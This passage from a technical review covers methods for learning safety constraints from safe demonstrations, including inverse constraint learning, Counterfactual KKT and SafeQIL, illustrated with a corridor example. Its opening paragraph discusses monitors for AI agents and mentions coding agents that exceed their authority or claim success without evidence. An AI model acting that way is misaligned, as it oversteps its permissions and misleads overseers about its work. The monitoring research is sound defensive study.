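Cho and colleagues got much better predictions by measuring how surprising each step was and training a classifier on labelled successes and failures. Their best AUROC was 0.941 overall and 0.894 on the one dataset with safety labels. The classifier needs examples of failure, so these results don't show what normal traces alone can achieve. A simpler monitor for coding agents, based on repeated loops and the number of different internal states visited, reached an F1 of 0.904. But 84.3% of those runs failed, so flagging every run would have scored 0.914.

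Other recent systems start with known bad behaviour. *AutoSpec* (2026) learns symbolic rules from human-labelled traces. On new code-execution tasks, its rules caught 91.7% of the unsafe cases with no false alarms. *AgentGuard* (2026) learns from reviewed traces in which a coding agent did something wrong, such as exceeding its authority or claiming success without evidence. Some of these traces ended with a plausible result, so a filter that kept every run with an acceptable outcome would have counted them as positive examples.

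## Inferring avoided states from rewards and comparison behaviour

If we know what an agent was trying to achieve, we can also learn from the routes it did not take. A robot that loses reward for every step but still takes a longer route probably had a reason to avoid the shorter one. Inverse constraint learning, which Qadri and colleagues studied, relies on this reasoning. The demonstrations are still positive-only, but the learner compares them with behaviour that would have earned more reward.

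### A detour of two steps

Take a corridor of ten cells, with the robot at A1 and its goal at E1:

```
A2  B2  C2  D2  E2
A1  B1  C1  D1  E1
```

The robot moves one cell at a time, up, down or sideways, and each step gives a reward of −1. The direct route through B1, C1 and D1 has a total reward of −4. An expert instead goes up to A2, along the top row and down from E2, for a total of −6. If the expert maximises total reward, at least one of B1, C1 and D1 must be a hazard.

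Three cells can each be safe or hazardous, which gives eight combinations. The detour rules out only the one in which all three are safe, leaving seven possible.

Suppose that only C1 is a hazard. The expert then has four routes of 6 steps, because it can go up at A or B and come down at D or E. If it goes up at B and comes down at D, it passes through B1 and D1, which shows that they are safe and leaves C1 as the only possible hazard. If it goes up at A and comes down at E, all three cells remain possible hazards. Since the four routes are equally long, the expert has no reason to choose the more informative one.

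Demonstrations of other tasks can shorten the list of possible hazards. If the expert later travels from A1 to B2 through B1, and from E1 to D2 through D1, only C1 is left, so the learner has located the hazard without anyone entering it.

INCAL+ would instead judge these cells by their distance from the nearest visited cell. B1, C1 and D1 are each one cell away, but if the corridor had a third row, its cells would be one cell away too. Any threshold θ small enough to reject B1, C1 and D1 would therefore also reject the third row, even though the detour gives no reason to suspect it, because no higher-reward route passes through it. More generally, a detour gives no evidence of a hazard that lies off every higher-reward route, so an unvisited corner usually remains undecided.

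### Other reasons for a detour

The argument depends on three assumptions about the expert, and each can fail in the corridor without any hazard being there.

The expert may have chosen badly. To allow for this, we can assume only that the cost of its route is at most 1 + δ times that of the best safe route. A lower-cost route then counts as evidence only if its cost is below 6/(1 + δ). With δ = 0.4 the limit is about 4.3, and the direct route still counts. With δ = 0.5 the limit is exactly 4, and the direct route no longer counts because its cost is not below the limit.

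The learner may also have the wrong reward. If B1, C1 and D1 are carpeted and each takes twice as long to cross, the direct route takes 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 7 units of time, and the detour is the best route even if every cell is safe. A learner that counts every cell as 1 will still search for a hazard to explain the detour.

An incorrect dynamics model causes a similar error. If the model allows a car to turn within 5 metres when it needs 8, the learner will find shortcuts that the driver could not have taken and will infer that they pass through forbidden places.

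### States that every explanation forbids

Glen Chou, Dmitry Berenson and Necmiye Ozay began turning the detour argument into an algorithm in 2018. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2019), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations with Grid and Parametric Representations*, give each cell a variable that is 1 if the cell is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The variables along each demonstration must add up to 0, and those along each cheaper route must add up to at least 1. In the corridor, the second condition is

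B1 + C1 + D1 ≥ 1

An integer program, a kind of optimisation problem with whole-number variables, then finds an assignment that meets all the conditions.

On a continuous floor, infinitely many routes score better than the demonstration on the task objective, so the algorithm samples them. It starts from the demonstration, picks a random direction in the space of trajectories, and moves a random distance along it, staying among trajectories that score better, are physically possible, and have the same start and goal. Repeating this gives a varied set of trajectories, each of which must break the hidden constraint somewhere.

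The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. Chou, Ozay and Berenson, in *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, therefore replace the grid with a shape with a few unknown parameters, such as a box with unknown edges. They call a state guaranteed unsafe if every version of the shape that fits the data forbids it. To test a state, they add the condition that it is safe and run the solver again. If no solution exists, the state is guaranteed unsafe.

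Knowing a hazard's shape can show that a cell is unsafe when the grid alone leaves this uncertain. If the corridor is known to have one rectangular hazard at least two cells wide, a demonstration of the outer detour leaves three possible hazards: B1 and C1, C1 and D1, or all three cells. C1 is in all of them, so it is guaranteed unsafe after a single demonstration.

The guarantee also depends on the number of boxes the learner can use. Chou and colleagues prove that it holds if the learner allows at least as many boxes as the true unsafe region needs. With too few, the learner can wrongly guarantee that a safe state is unsafe, although every box it finds overlaps a real hazard. The data can't show the maximum number of boxes needed, because the demonstrations may never come up against some of the hazards. The user can choose a generous number, but then fewer states will be guaranteed safe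 or unsafe.

Chou and colleagues note that an SMT solver can handle this problem when the shapes consist of linear inequalities. INCAL+ could therefore probably use the same evidence. It would require the formula to reject at least one point on each lower-cost trajectory, instead of labelling points unsafe because they are farther than θ from a visit. It would also need to tolerate some error, since one careless demonstration could leave the solver with no valid formula. Chou and colleagues handle this by seeking the constraint that explains as many of the lower-cost trajectories as possible.

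### The most likely explanation

Dexter Scobee and Shankar Sastry look for the most likely constraint instead of every constraint that fits the demonstrations. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning (PUCL) for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions* (Peng and Billard, 2024) summarises Scobee and Sastry's model, in which a trajectory that obeys the constraint has a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, and one that breaks it has probability zero. A greedy algorithm then adds the smallest number of forbidden states that makes the demonstrations as likely as possible.

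In the corridor, each extra step therefore makes a route about 2.7 times less likely. Sixteen routes from A1 to E1 never revisit a cell. The table shows how likely the outer detour is among them under different constraints.

| Forbidden cells | Probability of the outer detour |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| C1 | 25% |
| B1 alone, or D1 alone | 32% |
| B1 and D1 | 100% |

If C1 is the only real hazard, the model ranks it below B1 and D1, the safe cells beside it. Once the algorithm has forbidden those two, adding C1 gains nothing, so it forbids two safe cells and leaves C1 allowed. It makes this mistake because it treats the expert's arbitrary choice among four equally good routes as evidence of hazards. If the data contained all four routes, forbidding B1 or D1 would make some demonstrations impossible, and C1 would be the only cell worth adding. The method needs demonstrations that vary as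 much as the model predicts, and an expert with fixed habits won't provide them.

Later researchers replaced the list of cells with a neural network. Peng and Billard object that training then pushes the network's output towards "forbidden" for every state a reward-seeking policy visits and towards "safe" for every demonstrated state. These updates conflict for states in both sets, and the network may classify states the expert visited as forbidden.

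### Treating a policy's states as unlabelled

Their own method, *positive-unlabelled constraint learning*, doesn't assume that everything on a better trajectory is unsafe. It repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy to earn reward while avoiding whatever the current constraint forbids.
2. Compare each of its trajectories with the demonstration from the same starting point, and keep those that do at least as well, after an allowance for a suboptimal expert.
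3. On these trajectories, label a state unsafe if it is farther than a threshold from the nearest demonstrated state.
4. Train a neural network to separate the unsafe states from the demonstrated ones.

The threshold serves much the same purpose as θ in INCAL+, but it applies only to states that a successful policy visits. An unused third row in the corridor would therefore get no unsafe labels. But B1, C1 and D1 are equally far from the outer detour, so distance can't be used to tell which of them is the hazard. Peng and Billard used thresholds of 0.12 in one task and 0.03 in another, and they admit that choosing the threshold can be tricky.

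The method was tested on the position of a robot arm's hand. In the three-dimensional task, the arm had to avoid tall cylinders, and the method learned from ten demonstrations. The learned constraint covered 94.2% of the truly unsafe region, but only 47.6% of the region it ruled out was actually unsafe. A policy trained with it spent about 0.5% of its steps in the unsafe region. Ruling out safe positions did little harm because the arm could still reach its goal, but a task that required passing between the cylinders would be a harder test.

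### Counterfactual KKT

Peng and Billard find better trajectories by running a policy that may enter hazards in the process. An earlier method, ICSDICE, avoids new runs, but it needs a recorded dataset from policies that may have broken the constraint. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues presented *Counterfactual KKT*, which learns the constraint from safe demonstrations alone and generates the better trajectories inside a learned model.

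The method first trains a neural network on the expert's recorded steps to predict the next state from the current state and action. It then uses this model in two ways.

One use relies on the *Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions*, which describe what must be true at the best solution to a problem with constraints. Suppose a robot earns more reward the farther right it goes, but it stops at x = 3. If its dynamics don't explain the stop, there must be a boundary at 3. In the KKT conditions, the pull of the reward and the push of the constraints have to cancel out. For one step from state x to state x′ with action u, Zhang and colleagues write

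L = −r(x, u) + λ · ĉ(x, u) + ν · (f̂(x, u) − x′)

The known reward is r, the learned constraint is ĉ, which is positive where the state is unsafe, and the learned model is f̂. The weights λ and ν measure how strongly the constraint and the dynamics affect the solution. The slope of L is zero at an optimum. In the example, the reward is x and the constraint is x − 3, so the slope is −1 + λ, and λ must be 1.

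The network for ĉ minimises the following average over the demonstrated steps:

‖slope of L‖² + 10 · max(ĉ, 0)² + 0.01 · (λĉ)² + 0.1 · |ĉ|

The first term penalises forces that don't cancel out. The second penalises classifying a demonstrated state as unsafe, and the third penalises a constraint that exerts a force when the expert isn't at the boundary. The last term keeps ĉ from becoming very negative on all the demonstrations.

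In the exact conditions, ν links each step to the next. Zhang and colleagues dropped this link because including it made training break down numerically on two tasks and ruined the reward on the others. The resulting conditions are approximate, so a step that looks suboptimal by itself may be preparation for a later one.

### Synthetic shortcuts

The model's other use is to supply unsafe examples. The program takes 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration, randomly changes the actions, and uses the model to predict where the robot would have gone. It does this 64 times for each stretch. It scores each predicted path by its reward plus an estimate of the reward still to come, and keeps the paths that score higher than the expert's own actions. A second loss then trains ĉ to be high on them:

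average over kept paths of max(m − mean ĉ, 0)²

The margin m was 1 in the robot tasks. The full loss is the sum of the two.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a kept path must contain an unsafe state if the expert is globally optimal and both the model and the estimate of future reward are exact. If every state on the path were safe, the expert could have followed it and earned more reward. This is the corridor argument applied to a short stretch of a trajectory.

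All three conditions can fail. If the expert overlooked a safe improvement, the program may find it and label it unsafe. The estimate of future reward comes only from the expert's trajectories, so it may give a good score to a path that ends just before an unavoidable crash. That path would be labelled unsafe although it contains no violation, so ĉ would cover some states from which failure is certain, as well as failure itself.

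The loss also uses the mean of ĉ over the path, whereas the proof shows only that at least one state on the path is unsafe. In the reported tests, 75% to 100% of the states on kept paths were truly unsafe, depending on the task, and at least 92% of these paths contained a violation. These figures support using the mean on these tasks. They are weaker evidence that the selection rule works, because the random changes to actions were very large. Actions ranged from −1 to 1 and the noise had a standard deviation of 2, so most changed actions would have hit one end of that range. Violent movements may break a limit on joint speed whether or not they earn more reward. Comparing the kept paths with the rejected ones would show how much the rule contributes.

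When trained with only the synthetic-path loss, the network rejected every state in the test data on all five robot tasks, and with only the KKT loss it accepted too many states on four of the five. These results are close to the two useless answers that fit any positive-only dataset. Combining the losses works because each penalises the error that results from using the other alone.

### How well it worked, and with which reward

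On four simulated mazes, Counterfactual KKT reached an average intersection over union of 0.707 with the true unsafe region, compared with 0.425 for ICSDICE. To make the methods comparable, Zhang and colleagues had each one reject the 15% of positions it scored as most dangerous. This comparison measures how well a method ranks positions, but an engineer would also have to decide what fraction of the floor to reject.

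Each of the five robot tasks had a hidden limit on something such as speed or joint angle. The table gives the average number of steps per 1,000-step episode that violated the limit, over ten runs. The last column shows the results when the reward came from a neural network's predictions instead of the exact formula.

| Robot and hidden limit | ICSDICE | Counterfactual KKT | Counterfactual KKT, learned reward |
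|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 | 7.1 |
| Ant, joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 | 89.4 |
| Hopper, foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 | 65.1 |
| HalfCheetah, position | 83.0 | 54.3 | 133.5 |
| Walker, forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 | 138.0 |

With the exact reward, the new method had fewer violations than ICSDICE on every task. 

Counterfactual KKT learned the constraint from 50,000 recorded safe steps, whereas ICSDICE used 250,000 steps. The extra 200,000 came from policies that may have broken the limits. After learning the constraint, Zhang and colleagues also used these extra steps to train the robots' policies shown in the table, filtering out steps that the constraint classified as unsafe.

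With a learned reward, violations rose to between two and six times their former level, and on two tasks they exceeded those of ICSDICE. The KKT loss depends on the slope of the reward, which a network can get wrong even when it predicts the reward's size well. Also training the network to match the true slopes reduced violations on all five tasks, but someone who already knows those slopes has little need to learn the reward.

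There is less evidence about the effect of an incorrect dynamics model. Zhang and colleagues analyse a simpler version of the method, in which the form of the constraint is known and only one number has to be inferred. They prove that, under conditions that exclude borderline cases, a small error in the model's parameters causes at most a proportionally small error in that number. With one demonstration per task, this version recovered a limit of −3 as −2.98 for HalfCheetah but as −2.05 for Ant. The Ant estimate would wrongly exclude almost a full unit of the safe range. They link this larger error to demonstrations that fit the optimality conditions less well.

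The proof doesn't cover the neural version, whose model has to predict what happens after actions the expert never took. The model's errors can build up over 24 steps. Doubling the length to 48 steps raised HalfCheetah's violations from 54.3 to 80.2. We would expect this if the model became unreliable farther ahead, but the runs varied too much to be sure.

### Putting the suspicion into the agent's values

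Papadopoulos and Vouros's algorithm, SafeQIL, trains an agent directly, without trying to recover a constraint. It learns *Q-values*, which estimate how much total reward will follow from taking an action in a given state, and lowers them where the agent strays from the demonstrations.

A second network, the *discriminator*, estimates the probability φ that a state came from the demonstrations and not from the agent's own runs. The agent's reward for a step is in effect

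φ · (task reward) + (1 − φ) · ln φ

With a task reward of 1, a state with φ = 0.9 is worth about 0.89, and a state with φ = 0.1 is worth about −1.97. Because Q-values add up future rewards, an action that leads from an unfamiliar state back to familiar ones still gets a high Q-value, so the agent can learn to recover. The algorithm also penalises a Q-value in an unfamiliar state if it exceeds the value at a similar demonstrated state. The printed formula for finding that demonstrated state picks the one with the lowest cosine similarity, which is the least similar, so it should presumably use cosine distance.

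The method depends on unfamiliar states being unsafe. The reward affects the agent's incentive to enter them but, unlike in the corridor, isn't evidence about which of them are hazards. A safe shortcut that the demonstrators never used gets the same penalty as a hazard. The agent also has to run in the environment during training, where it can enter real hazards, and training doesn't produce a formula that someone can read or check.

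Papadopoulos and Vouros tested SafeQIL on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with 40 human demonstrations for each. In the Goal task, SafeQIL's average cost was 34.2 per episode, 30% lower than that of an agent trained without any constraint. But its reward was 81% lower, at 5.3 compared with 27.5, so it incurred more cost per unit of reward. The human demonstrators earned a reward of 11.4 and incurred no cost. On the two tasks with a simulated car, SafeQIL cut the cost by about three quarters, but its reward was negative.

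The size of the penalty may be part of the reason. If the Goal episodes lasted the usual 1,000 steps, the demonstrators earned about 0.011 per step. With a task reward that small, the formula above is positive only when φ is above roughly 0.9, so the agent loses reward even in states that the discriminator scores as fairly familiar.

Removing either the limit on Q-values or the matching by similarity slightly lowered the average cost in the Goal task, to 29.0 and 30.3 respectively. Both remain in the method because costs varied much more between runs without them, though three runs of each version are weak evidence of that.

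### Asking for the right demonstration

The corridor's hazard was hard to locate because the expert happened to take an uninformative route. A learner that can choose the task could have the expert travel from B1 to D1. The direct route passes only through C1, so a detour would immediately identify C1 as the hazard.

Qiu and colleagues automate such requests. They represent the constraint with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives an estimate at every position together with a measure of how uncertain it is. Each round works as follows:

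1. Use the KKT conditions to find the points where the demonstrations press against the hidden boundary, and the direction the boundary faces there.
2. Fit the Gaussian process to these points and draw several possible boundaries from it.
3. On each possible boundary, find the point where the model is most uncertain.
4. Choose a start and a goal on either side of that point, so that the shortest safe path between them should touch the boundary there, and ask for a demonstration.

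In simulations with a wheeled vehicle and three differently shaped obstacles, the learned constraint misclassified between 0% and 0.44% of test positions. With randomly chosen starts and goals, it misclassified 0.9% to 5.1%. For a simulated quadcopter, the error fell from 5.8% to 0.8%. The errors with random starts and goals were mostly near the edges of obstacles.

The method depends crucially on the demonstrator passing as close to the obstacle as possible. In the simulations, the demonstrator was an optimisation program that knew the true constraint. If a person always kept half a metre away from a table, the method would infer a table half a metre too large on every side, and further requests would confirm the mistake. A wrong cost function or wrong dynamics would also shift the boundary, because the method uses both to infer where the obstacle must have changed the path.

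The learner might also ask for a start or goal that is inside a hazard, because the required probability of safety was only 0.55, and 0.3 for some endpoints. A human demonstrator would need to be able to refuse. The refusal would be useful because it would label a position as unsafe without anyone going there.

### A few bad trajectories

A recorded failure can replace the assumption that the expert was optimal. Suppose a robot takes the direct route through the corridor and a supervisor marks the run as unsafe. If the start and goal are safe, at least one of B1, C1 and D1 must be a hazard. The detour supported the same conclusion, but the inference from the failure holds even if the robot moved clumsily, the reward was wrong or the floor was carpeted.

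The label applies to the whole run, so the learner must still work out which step was unsafe. This is a *multiple-instance learning* problem, in which each label covers a group of examples and a group is positive if at least one member is. *SafeMIL* (2025) uses this approach to learn a cost for individual states and actions from trajectories marked as undesirable, then trains a policy to avoid the high-cost ones. The undesirable trajectories give evidence only about the hazards they entered. They also have to exist already, perhaps from accidents or a simulator, because collecting them on purpose would cause the harm that positive-only learning is meant to avoid.

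Tortoioli had such data in the episodes that her filter discarded. She could have removed every position in them that was close to one in the violation-free episodes, and treated the rest as possibly unsafe. But she would have needed to store more of each episode. She kept only every fifth position, so if a robot spent a single step inside a hazard, there was a four in five chance that the unsafe position was missing from the record.
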